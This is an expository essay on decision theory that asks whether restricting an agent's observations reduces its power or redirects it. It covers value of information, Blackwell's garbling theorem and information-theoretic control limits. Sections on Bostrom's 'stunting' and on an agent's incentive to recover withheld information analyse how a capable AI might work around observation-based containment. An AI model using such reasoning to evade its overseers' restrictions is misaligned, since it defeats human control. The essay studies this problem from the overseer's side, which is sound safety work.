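# Does restricting what an agent can observe reduce its optimization power or redirect it?

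## What it means to restrict observation, and what could happen as a result

In decision theory, an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a chess program or the controller of a heating system. Most agents act partly on what they observe. Restricting an agent's observation means removing, blurring or delaying some of what it would otherwise see, without changing its goal or its available actions. The agent may then do worse. It may also behave differently, by playing safe, relying on other clues, or taking extra steps to find out what it can no longer see. Anyone who hopes to limit an agent by withholding information needs to know whether doing so will weaken the agent or redirect it.

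Cooking a hamburger is a small example of the problem. The meat is safe once its inside has reached 160°F, but the cook cannot see that temperature. Colour, the obvious clue, is unreliable. According to *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness*, from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), some patties look well done at 131°F. When government researchers cooked fresh ground beef from shops across the country, more than a quarter of the patties turned brown before they were safe. Some lean patties stay pink above 160°F. Until June 1997, FSIS told cooks without a thermometer to wait until the pink was gone. It then began advising cooks to use a thermometer and not to trust the colour.

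### States, beliefs and policies

The state is the set of facts that determine what each action leads to, whether or not the agent can see them. For the cook, it is whether the patty has reached 160°F. An observation, or signal, is what the agent learns before it acts. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations. One example is "serve if the display shows 160, otherwise keep cooking." A policy is blind if its actions are statistically independent of the state, and sighted if they are not. An example of a blind policy is the hand brake in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), which does the same thing whatever the car is doing.

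Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a safe, juicy patty is worth 10, a safe but dry one 7, and an unsafe one 0. The patty is equally likely to be done or underdone, and the cook can either serve it now or leave it on until it is certain to be safe but dry. If the grill has a built-in temperature display, the cook serves the done patties and leaves the others on, for an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5. Without the display, serving at once yields 5 on average and cooking longer yields 7, so the cook can get at most 7. The difference of 1.5 is the display's value of information. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling all the numbers or adding 100 to each would change none of the cook's choices. A loss of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to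 other differences on the same scale, such as the 3 points between a juicy patty and a dry one.

A belief is the agent's probability distribution over states, given everything it has observed and done. Bayes' rule says how a new observation should change it:

P(done | brown) = P(brown | done) × P(done) / P(brown)

Suppose, for simplicity, that every safe patty is brown and that a quarter of the underdone ones are brown too. Then half of all patties are brown and safe, and another eighth are brown and unsafe. A cook who sees a brown patty should raise the probability that it is safe from 50% to 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. Under these assumptions, a pink patty is certainly underdone.

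Information theory measures the same change in bits. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures how uncertain it is. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and eight have three bits. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The display provides the full one bit about whether the patty is done. Colour provides about 0.55 bits, because a pink patty leaves no uncertainty but a brown one leaves 0.72 bits.

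### Ways of restricting observation

Switching off the display hides a variable completely, while other restrictions only make the reading less accurate. Touchette and Lloyd analyze two kinds of poor sensor. The first is coarse and reports only which cell of a grid the state lies in. If a temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in an 80-degree range, a sensor with 10-degree cells supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits about it, and one with 20-degree cells supplies 2. The second sensor adds random noise. When the state and the noise both follow bell curves, with variances P and N, the reading carries ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits, so noise with the same variance as the state leaves half a bit. When the added noise does not depend on the state, as here, statisticians call the noisy signal a garbling of the original.

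Delaying an observation is harmless if the state changes slowly and the decision can wait. A perfect reading that arrives after the patty has been served is useless for that patty, though it may help with the next one.

An agent may also receive a signal that it cannot decode, such as a cook whose thermometer has no numbers on its scale. The thermometer still responds to temperature, but the cook doesn't know which temperature each reading represents. A Bayesian cook treats that relationship as another part of the hidden state, and can infer it by dipping the thermometer in ice water and then in boiling water. An undecodable signal is therefore a more fragile restriction than a missing one, because a few known cases may be enough to undo it permanently.

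Removing memory also restricts observation, because a policy can depend only on the part of the history that the agent still has. For example, FSIS notes that ground beef that is already brown when raw will not change colour as it cooks. A cook who has forgotten that a patty was red can therefore infer much less from its brown colour about whether it has cooked than one who remembers.

Restricting what an agent can observe is different from limiting what it can do or changing what it wants. A grill that shuts itself off after four minutes limits the cook's actions, and a bonus for fast service changes the cook's goal, though either might produce the same burger as a broken temperature display. The distinction between restricting observation and limiting action is hard to draw when an action's only use is to reveal something. Taking the thermometer out of the kitchen drawer removes an action,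 while a cook whose built-in display is switched off can still check the temperature if the thermometer is there.

### Two measures of optimization power

Optimization power is how far an agent can push outcomes toward its goal. One way to measure it is the best expected utility the agent can attain, which for the cook fell from 8.5 to 7. Another is to count bits. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed asking how often an outcome at least as good would turn up without any optimization, and taking the logarithm:

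bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, under the baseline)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. The agent has exerted 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. To score an action with uncertain results, one averages the bits over its possible outcomes.

In the kitchen example, bits of optimization and expected utility rank two cooks differently. Take as a baseline that the three outcomes (juicy, dry, unsafe) are equally likely. A cautious cook without a display leaves every patty on and always gets a dry one. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as dry, so this cook scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. A reckless cook serves every patty at once. Half the time the patty is juicy, which scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and half the time it is unsafe,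 which scores zero. The reckless cook therefore has a higher average score, 0.79 bits, but a lower expected utility, 5 compared with the cautious cook's 7.

They differ because the count of bits uses only the order of the outcomes. It leaves out how much worse an unsafe burger is than a dry one, which is usually what matters for decisions under uncertainty. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a related difficulty with scoring a whole sequence of states. One can number the states by rank and calculate with those numbers, but the ranking doesn't justify spacing them equally.

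Attempts to fix this have run into problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst one, but finds that including a terrible outcome that never occurs can push the score arbitrarily close to zero. The same post examines a proposal by John Wentworth, who converts a utility function u into a probability distribution proportional to 2 to the power u(x), so that maximizing expected utility becomes minimizing a cross-entropy, measured in bits. But these bits still measure utility, and doubling the utilities doubles them. For cases where the utility function is known, Yudkowsky had allowed for a different variant, which measures how rare a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. By this measure, the cautious cook again comes out ahead.

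The baseline is another weak point. One commenter on the 2023 post imagined two buttons that take the same effort to press, one delivering the best possible world and the other a taco. The two outcomes differ enormously in bits of optimization. Yudkowsky accepted that the measure doesn't capture how impressive a feat is or how much effort it takes, and that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems, but he offered it as an ideal standard.

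Control theorists also use bits to measure entropy reduction, which is the uncertainty of the state before the controller acts minus the uncertainty afterwards. This measure suits a thermostat or an autopilot, whose job is to hold something steady, but it suits the cook badly because consistently bad results score well. The cautious cook makes a dry burger every time without the display, so the outcome has zero entropy, whereas half the burgers are juicy and half are dry with the display, which gives one bit. The cook therefore scores better when the display breaks, and a cook who burned every burger would score just as well. Touchette and Lloyd do not present entropy reduction as a universal goal. They note that an engineer might instead minimize the distance to a target or the energy used, or might want entropy to rise.

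### What the agent may do about it

Sometimes a restriction changes nothing. Suppose the display is off, the drawer is empty and an unsafe burger counts as −10 instead of 0. Serving a brown patty now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, less than the 7 from continuing to cook it. The cook therefore leaves every patty on, whether brown or pink, so hiding the colour would not change what the cook does or reduce the expected utility.

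A restriction can also make an agent worse at a task without changing how it goes about it. Someone asked whether a visible coin shows heads or tails will always be right. If the coin is covered, they still have to say heads or tails, but they are right only half the time. They can't give a more cautious answer, use a clue or lift the cover, so they have no other approach to switch to.

The cook has more room to adapt, and the best course depends on what is still within reach. With unsafe burgers back at 0, and a thermometer in the drawer that costs half a point of trouble for each use, the figures are these:

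| What the cook can use | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in display | Serve if done, otherwise cook on | 8.5 |
| Colour and thermometer | Cook pink patties on, measure brown ones | 8.19 |
| Thermometer only | Measure every patty | 8.0 |
| Colour only | Serve if brown | 7.625 |
| Nothing | Cook every patty on | 7.0 |

With no information about the state, the cook hedges by choosing the act that is tolerable in every state. An agent with some information can hedge partially. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and pushes it back by that amount. If the sensor's noise has the same variance as the system, this leaves the system as scattered as before, because the sensor's error replaces the original one. Their improved controller multiplies the reading by P/(P + N), where P is the system's variance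 and N is the noise's variance. In this case the factor is one half, and the system's variance falls by half. As the noise grows, the best correction for a given reading gets smaller.

Colour is a substitute signal, a variable the cook can still observe that carries information about the hidden one. Using the thermometer is a probe, an action taken at least partly to gain information. A cook who uses both can judge the pink patties by colour and needs to measure only the brown ones, and so does better than a cook who has to measure them all.

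In every row below the first, the cook is worse off than with the display and also acts differently. Losing the display has caused both a loss, meaning a fall in the best result the agent can reach, and a redirection, meaning a change in how the agent goes about reaching it. The loss often explains the redirection. A cook with no clues loses 1.5 points when the display fails, so a thermometer is worth using only if using it takes away less than 1.5 points. A cook who can see colour loses only 0.875, and so has less reason to get the thermometer from the drawer. An agent can also be redirected without loss. If a second display shows the same temperature in Celsius, the cook looks there and the burgers are just as good.

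### Bostrom's stunting

In AI safety, the question goes back at least to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides ways of controlling a very capable AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. One form of capability control is "stunting". According to a 2014 summary by the philosopher John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stunting could mean running the system on slow hardware, giving it less memory, or limiting the data it can process. Slow hardware restricts computation, while reducing memory and limiting data restrict observation. Boxing, a related method, also restricts observation when it cuts off a system's inputs as well as its outputs.

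Bostrom doubted that stunting would be easy to get right. Too much of it leaves ordinary dumb software, and too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicap. Data deprivation is also difficult, because data that look narrow to people may imply facts about other things or bear on other fields in ways that nobody has noticed. Developers who confined an AI to facts about peptide chemistry might wrongly believe that they had kept it ignorant of everything else. A strong enough mind might also work out a good deal by reasoning alone. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's December 2014 notes on the chapter, repeats the warning. In the discussion under the notes, one reader proposed censoring all program code from an AI's inputs so that it could not learn to rewrite itself. Another replied that a grasp of structure is probably part of general intelligence, and that the system could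 build the equivalent of a program in its own memory.

Bostrom's caveat is that the peptide data may carry information about the rest of the world, as a patty's colour carries information about its temperature. This is a strong reason not to judge a restriction by the dataset's label, but it doesn't imply that intelligence can make up for every missing observation. In the kitchen example above, colour carries 0.55 bits about whether a patty is done, and a cleverer cook who sees only the colour can't get more information than that from it.

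## Why free information never hurts a lone expected-utility agent, and which restrictions cost nothing

The cook in the kitchen example did better with the temperature display than without it, and different numbers could not have made the display a handicap. An expected-utility maximizer with no other agents to consider can always expect to do at least as well with a free signal as without it, because it could ignore the signal and act as before. Decision theorists call this the value-of-information theorem. Its proof also shows when a signal has no value and hiding it therefore does no harm.

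### The proof

Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s, given whatever it has already observed. Let u(a, s) be the utility of action a in that state, and P(x | s) the probability of receiving signal x there. Without the signal, the best the agent can do is to choose the action with the highest average utility:

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

With the signal, it updates its belief and then chooses. Its prospects beforehand are the average, over the signals it might get, of the best it could do after each:

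V₁ = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) u(a, s)

By Bayes' rule, P(x) P(s | x) equals p(s) P(x | s). Moving P(x) inside the maximum, which is harmless because it is never negative, gives:

V₁ = Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ p(s) P(x | s) u(a, s)

The first formula can take the same shape. In every state the agent gets some signal or other, so the probabilities P(x | s) add up to 1, and multiplying by them changes nothing:

V₀ = maxₐ Σₓ Σₛ p(s) P(x | s) u(a, s)

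The two expressions now differ only in whether the agent maximizes before or after summing over signals. For each signal x, the action that is best without the signal contributes no more to the sum than the best action for that x, so V₀ cannot exceed V₁. The two are equal when a single action is best after every signal that might arrive, and otherwise V₁ is larger.

### A venture with an uncertain payoff

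An investor can back a venture or decline it. The venture pays 10 in the good state, which has a probability of 0.6, and −20 in the bad one. Declining pays 0. Backing it without knowing the state has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so an uninformed investor declines and gets 0. An investor who could see the state would back the venture only when it was good, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so perfect information is worth 6.

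Now suppose the investor gets a forecast that is right with probability q in either state, where q is at least one half. Backing the venture only after a favourable forecast yields 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 20, or 14q − 8. The investor can still decline whatever the forecast, so the forecast is worth max(0, 14q − 8):

| Chance that the forecast is right | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
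| 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 6 |

The forecast has no value until q passes 8/14, or about 0.571. The investor backs the venture only if the good state is at least twice as likely as the bad one, which means a probability of at least two thirds. With q = 0.55, a favourable forecast raises that probability from 60% to about 65%, so the investor still declines. With q = 0.8, a favourable forecast raises it to 86%, and the investor backs the venture.

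The theorem concerns averages, so information can still hurt in a particular case. With q = 0.8, there is an 8% chance that the state is bad and the forecast favourable, and the investor then loses 20 that a blind investor would have kept. Even true evidence can mislead. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. This person would stay in at first, but goes out on learning that it isn't raining, because the expected utility of going out is now 10. If it is windy, they get 6 and would have done better not knowing. They should still want to find out whether it is raining, since a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of 8 average 9.33, compared with 8 for staying in without finding out.

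### Hosiasson, Ramsey, Savage and Good

The theorem answers a question that puzzled philosophers of probability for decades. If a probability is correct relative to some body of evidence, why is one based on more evidence any better? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the question in C. D. Broad's 1914 work and in John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921), where Keynes called it "highly perplexing". A. J. Ayer raised it again in 1957, using the example of a bet on a racehorse.

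The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published an answer in *Mind* in 1931, comparing two series of bets that differ only in how much the bettor knows about each case. Torsell illustrates the argument with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and the average coin 50%. Two fifths of the coins must then be red. If the bettor wins or loses 1 on each toss, someone who can't see the colours expects to gain nothing, whichever side they back. Someone who can see them backs heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to gain 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 per toss.

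Hosiasson first assumed that events would occur exactly as often as the bettor's probabilities implied, so the better-informed bettor's advantage was in actual winnings. A second argument used expected gains instead and dropped most of that assumption. According to Torsell, Hosiasson's mathematics is substantially the same as in the statistician I. J. Good's later proof, although Good's result covers any decision, not just repeated bets, and treats every probability as a degree of belief.

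The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had also reached the result in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that were still unpublished when he died in 1930. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reproduces Ramsey's diagram, which plots the best attainable expected utility against the agent's probability for some proposition. The curve sags between its ends because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each action. For the investor, it is flat at 0 up to a probability of two thirds and then climbs to 10. Information moves the agent to one of several possible points on the horizontal axis, whose average is the starting point. The average height of the curve at those points is at least its height at the start, and the difference is the value of the information.

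Leonard Savage proved a version of the result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good's three-page note of 1967 became the standard reference in philosophy. The name came from engineering, where Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) treated the value of information as the price a decision maker should be willing to pay for it.

Good argued that his justification for gathering new evidence also applies to using the evidence one already has, which was the subject of Ayer's question. He said that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore covers memory as well as sensors, so a lone expected-utility agent never expects to gain from forgetting.

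### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms explains that the proof uses Savage's version of expected utility, in which the agent's choice has no bearing on how likely each state is. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's alternative, where an action can count as evidence about the state.

The signal must be free, in time and effort as well as money. If getting it reduces utility by c, the agent should get it only when its value exceeds c. Looking must also not change the state or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so he can't use it later.

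The agent must also expect to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner about to receive a brain parasite that will make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner has good reason to avoid the experiment, and so does a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst option. Pettigrew adds that what the agent learns must be true, and that exactly one of the things it might learn must be true in any given state.

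Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that the theorem also holds when an observation, such as a glimpse in poor light, makes the agent more confident of something without making it certain of anything. Ramsey's diagram requires only that the agent's present belief equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have later. An agent that expected new information to make it more confident of a particular claim, on average, would violate this condition.

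### What a restriction costs is what the agent would pay to undo it

Let X be what the agent would normally observe, and Y what it can still observe under a restriction. Let V(X) and V(Y) be the best expected utility it can attain with each. The loss from the restriction is V(X) − V(Y), the value of the removed information to an agent that still has Y.

Now offer the agent X again, at a price of c units of utility to be paid whatever happens. If it accepts, it can expect V(X) − c. If it refuses, it keeps V(Y). It should therefore accept any price below V(X) − V(Y), so:

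loss from the restriction = value of the information removed = most the agent would pay to get it back

An overseer cannot make the loss from a restriction large while keeping the agent's incentive to recover the information small. Taking a perfect forecast away from the investor weakens the investor by 6 and creates a reason to spend up to 6 on recovering it. If nobody sells another forecast, the investor still has that incentive but cannot act on it.

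If an agent can work around a restriction, it loses at most the price of the cheapest complete workaround. Suppose an auditor will reveal the state for a fee of 2. An investor deprived of the free forecast hires the auditor and gets 4, so the restriction costs the investor 2 rather than 6. The investor would pay up to 2 to have it lifted, so the equation still holds.

These values are in utility. They translate directly into money only when each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. For any other agent, the value in money is the payment that would leave the agent exactly as well off with the information as without it.

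The loss also depends on what else the agent can see. If the kitchen has duplicate displays, losing one does no harm unless the other is lost too. With weak signals, the first loss can do all the harm. One forecast that is right 55% of the time is worthless to the investor, but two such forecasts are useful if their errors are independent given the state. The investor can then back the venture only when both are favourable, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.55² × 10 − 0.4 × 0.45² × 20 = 0.195. Removing either forecast eliminates the whole gain, and removing the other then makes no further difference. The successive losses add up to the same total in any order. But an overseer who tested each forecast on its own would wrongly conclude that the pair was useless to the investor.

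### Restrictions that cost nothing

Hiding a signal leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged when the inequality in the proof holds with equality. This happens if, for each thing the agent can still observe, one action is best whatever the hidden signal would have been. Hiding a forecast with q = 0.57 meets this condition because the forecast is too weak to change the decision. Hiding a duplicate display also meets it.

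An agent also doesn't need more detail than its decision requires. If the cook only needs to know whether a patty has reached 160°F, replacing the display with a light that comes on at 160 removes most of the information about temperature but doesn't affect the burgers. Hiding facts is also harmless if they don't affect the payoffs and aren't clues to facts that do.

The equation above implies that an agent that does just as well without a piece of information has no reason to seek it out. So if such an agent would give up something to learn a hidden fact, hiding that fact has already made the agent worse off.

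The value of a forecast depends on the agent's goal. Consider a second investor who would lose only 10 in the bad state. Without a forecast, this investor backs the venture, for an expected utility of 2. A forecast is useful only if it might give the investor a reason to pull out, so its value is max(0, 10q − 6). A forecast with q = 0.59 is worth 0.26 to the first investor and nothing to the second, although both have the same beliefs and the same two options. An overseer who doesn't know how much the investor could lose can't tell whether hiding the forecast will reduce the investor's expected utility.

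### Comparing restrictions without knowing the goal

Some restrictions are worse than others for every goal. Suppose the investor receives a report that can be favourable, mixed or unfavourable, with these probabilities:

| State | Favourable | Mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A clerk who dislikes ambiguity passes on the clear reports unchanged, but tosses a coin over each mixed one and labels it favourable or unfavourable accordingly. A second matrix describes the clerk, with a row for each report that comes in and a column for each that goes out. Multiplying the two gives what the investor sees:

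```
| 0.6  0.3  0.1 |     | 1    0   |     | 0.75  0.25 |
| 0.1  0.3  0.6 |  ×  | 0.5  0.5 |  =  | 0.25  0.75 |
                      | 0    1   |
```

These matrices come from QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture. The new report is a garbling of the old one because the clerk's coin is independent of the state. The new report is a forecast with q = 0.75 and is worth 2.5 to the investor. The original was worth 2.8, since the investor would have backed only the ventures it reported as favourable. The difference of 0.3 is the expected loss from backing mixed ventures that the coin labels favourable.

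No second clerk could undo the garbling. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, a favourable report would originally have raised the investor's belief in the good state to 6/7. After the garbling, that belief can reach at most 3/4. Shuffling the reports further can only average the possible beliefs together, so it can't produce a belief outside their existing range.

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell states that one signal is worth at least as much as another to every expected-utility agent, whatever its goal, options and prior beliefs, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because an agent with the first signal can garble it privately and then follow any policy designed for the second.

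For the other direction, we need to show that if signal B is not a garbling of signal A, there is a goal for which an agent with B does better than any agent with A. When there are finitely many states and signals, we can represent each garbling of A as a point in space. These points form a convex set, because choosing at random between two garblings produces another garbling. Since B lies outside this set, a flat surface separates B from it, and the orientation of that surface gives the payoffs that define the goal.

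Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, adopted this way of comparing signals from H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman. He proved the full equivalence for two states but left open whether it holds for more. Sherman and Charles Stein then extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that limit. The 1951 paper also shows that if B is a garbling of A, then B combined with an independent third signal is no better for any agent than A combined with the same signal.

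In one of Blackwell's examples, a statistician knows how common two characteristics are and wants to know whether they are related. Suppose 1% of people have a disease and 30% smoke. The statistician must decide whether the two are independent or are linked to a specific known degree, and can sample from people with the disease, people without it, smokers or non-smokers. Sampling from the rarest group, people with the disease, is best whatever the statistician intends to do with the answer. Sampling from people without the disease is worst. Smokers and non-smokers fall in between, and neither is better than the other for every purpose.

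Such ties are common, because most pairs of signals are not garblings of each other. In another exercise from QuantEcon, the two states are equally likely. Inspection A exposes half of the bad ventures and never condemns a good one. Inspection B certifies half of the good ventures and never certifies a bad one. Each agent can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the venture is good, but one agent pays 0.2 for it and the other 0.6. Their best expected utilities are as follows:

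| | State visible | Inspection A only | Inspection B only | Nothing visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket costs 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ticket costs 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

The agent with the cheap ticket will buy it unless it learns that the venture is bad. Only inspection A can show that, so allowing this agent only inspection B has the same effect as allowing it no inspection. The agent with the expensive ticket needs evidence that the venture is good before it will buy, and B is more useful to it than A. An overseer choosing which inspection to allow would therefore have to know which agent it was dealing with.

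An arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can also destroy the ranking. Blackwell gives an example with three possible states in which one signal is a garbling of another before such a change but not after it. Two independently designed sensors will seldom be comparable, so an overseer can be most confident that the ranking holds when it creates the restriction itself, by adding noise to an existing signal or deleting part of it.

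If we know something about the agent's goal, we may be able to compare more pairs of signals. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) characterizes all the rankings of signals that, like Blackwell's, can be interpreted in terms of both value and information. These are the rankings generated by a family of value functions that contains the pointwise maximum of any two of its members. Blackwell's order uses all convex functions. A smaller family imposes fewer conditions, so it can rank pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked.

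### More bits can be worth less

Counting the bits that restrictions leave is not a reliable way to compare them, even though garbling a signal never increases its mutual information with the state. The two inspections each carry 0.31 bits about the state, but for each agent, one is worth more than the other.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, constructed a sharper case. It can be pictured as a hunt for a prize that is behind the left door with probability 3/8, behind the right door with probability 1/4, and otherwise absent. The agent opens one door and gets 1 if the prize is there. Blind, it opens the left door and wins 3/8 of the time. It might receive either of two signals, each of which is a light that is on half the time:

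| Where the prize is | Chance that light 1 is on | Chance that light 2 is on |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1/3 | 0 |
| Left door | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Right door | 1 | 1 |

Light 2 carries 0.66 bits about the state and light 1 only 0.31. But the agent can raise its chance of winning from 3/8 to 1/2 by opening the right-hand door when light 1 is on and the left-hand door when it is off. Light 2 doesn't improve the chance. Most of what the agent learns from it is whether there is a prize, which the agent can't change. Light 1 is better at distinguishing the left-hand door from the right-hand one.

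Suppose someone scrambles light 2's input so that it can no longer distinguish an absent prize from one behind the left door. The light now responds to a random pick between the two, so it comes on a third of the time in both cases, which makes it identical to light 1. Scrambling has raised its value from zero to 1/8 while cutting its bits by more than half. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which covers only noise added to a signal after it leaves the sensor. Noise added beforehand, which Rauh and colleagues call pre-garbling, can raise a signal's value. An overseer who wants to be sure of not helping an agent should therefore blur the readings the agent receives and leave the sensor's input alone.

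### When a little information is worth nothing

A forecast that is right 57% of the time is worth no more to the investor than a coin toss. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that something similar happens in a wide class of problems. Under their conditions, a graph of a signal's value against its quality has a slope of zero at the point where the signal carries no information. Unless the signal is useless at every quality, the graph must get steeper somewhere. Economists call this a nonconcavity, because it reverses the usual pattern in which the first unit of a good is worth the most.

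Suppose an agent must guess a number that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and it loses the square of its error. Its signal is right with probability (1 + θ)/2. The best guess is θ or −θ, depending on the signal, and the signal's value is θ². A signal that is right 55% of the time has θ = 0.1, so it provides only 1% of the value of perfect information. The benefit is this small because it is the product of two small quantities, the shift in the agent's belief and the resulting change in its guess.

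Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, give a general version of this reasoning. When θ is close to zero, the agent does almost the same thing, a₀, whatever the signal. Changes in its policy have no first-order effect, because the policy was already the best available. What remains is the effect of the changing signal probabilities:

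V′(0) = Σₛ p(s) u(a₀, s) Σₓ dP(x | s)/dθ

In each state the signal probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and the slope is 0.

The argument works only if the signal improves smoothly from being uninformative and the best policy converges to a single action as the information disappears. Radner and Stiglitz also assumed finitely many states and signals, a restriction that Chade and Schlee remove under further conditions. The result can fail when the agent is initially indifferent between actions. If the investor's initial belief were exactly two thirds, even the slightest hint would determine the best action, and a forecast would be worth (20/3)(2q − 1), which rises as soon as q exceeds 1/2.

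It can also fail when the information is rare but conclusive. Suppose the investor has a 1% chance of learning the state for certain and otherwise learns nothing. This information is worth 1% of 6, or 0.06, and its value grows in proportion to the chance. It contains slightly less than 0.01 bits, while the forecast with q = 0.57 contains about 0.014 bits and is worth nothing.

Much therefore depends on what "a little information" means. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the quantity of information by how far a signal moves beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy. Many different signals carry the same quantity. If the agent gets the one most useful for its decision, the nonconcavity disappears and even the smallest quantity always has positive value. If it gets the least useful one, and has finitely many actions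 worth considering, then for almost any starting belief a small enough quantity is worth nothing. So if an overseer limits an agent to a small number of bits, those bits are valuable if the agent chooses them but may be worthless if the overseer does.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives an overseer a test that doesn't depend on the agent's goal. The test uses the rate at which a signal becomes informative, starting from no information. If that rate is zero, the first increment of information has no marginal value for any agent, but if it is positive, the increment has marginal value for at least one goal.

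It is less clear how often the conditions hold in practice. Several well-known models of the demand for information avoid the nonconcavity by measuring information as a number of observations with normally distributed noise, so that even the first observation is quite informative. Chade and Schlee reply that value can also rise at an increasing rate with sample size, and they give an example in which it does so throughout. They conclude that their own conditions are strong, but that a nonconcavity is hard to rule out in any very general model. They also show that changing the units doesn't remove the nonconcavity's practical effect, because the cost of information has to be converted along with its value.

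That effect is a tendency to buy either a lot of information or none. Let θ = 2q − 1 be the accuracy of the investor's forecast, so that its value is max(0, 7θ − 1), and let accuracy cost k per unit. The investor buys a perfect forecast if k is below 6 and none if k is above 6. Buying partial accuracy is never the best choice. An investor whose forecast has been blurred until it is no better than a coin toss would pay nothing to make it right 57% of the time, but up to 3.2 to make it right 80% of the time.

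## How much optimization a bit of observation buys

The investor's forecasts showed that a bit of information does not raise utility by a fixed amount. Optimization can also be measured in bits, and Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit for an agent that tries to make a system's state more predictable. Each bit the agent observes adds at most one bit of optimization, compared with a blind agent that may start from a much easier position. Compared with a blind agent that starts from the same position, four observed bits can add more than fifteen bits of optimization.

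### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Suppose a system starts in state X, the agent takes an action A, and the system ends in state X′. The agent wants to reduce the system's entropy, and ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the number of bits it removes. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that:

ΔH ≤ B + I(X; A)

I(X; A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which is zero for a blind policy. An observation adds to it only if it affects what the agent does. B is the most entropy that any blind policy can remove, taken over all starting distributions, not just the one the agent faces. Touchette and Lloyd left this condition implicit in 2000 and stated it explicitly in their 2004 paper.

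Their simplest example is a single bit that the agent can either leave alone or flip. Flipping only swaps the two states, so a blind agent can't make the bit more predictable, and B is zero. An agent that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. If the bit starts as a fair coin toss, this agent observes one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the result is 1 one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The agent has then removed 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the sensor reading and the original bit.

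The agent doesn't always remove this much entropy per bit of information. If the bit starts out as 1 in 80% of cases and the agent follows the same procedure with the same sensor, it uses 0.36 bits of information to remove 0.25 bits of entropy.

To prove the theorem, sort the occasions on which the agent acts by the action it takes, and look only at those on which it takes some particular action a. The starting state then has the distribution P(X | a), and the agent does exactly what a blind agent that always takes a would do. No blind agent can remove more than B bits from any starting distribution, so:

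H(X | a) − H(X′ | a) ≤ B

Averaging over the actions gives H(X | A) − H(X′ | A) ≤ B. Someone who doesn't know which action the agent took is at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | A). Therefore:

ΔH ≤ H(X) − H(X | A) + B = I(X; A) + B

A sighted policy is in effect a collection of blind policies, each handling a narrower range of states. Its observations create new starting distributions for those blind policies, so B has to allow for every distribution.

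### A guessing game

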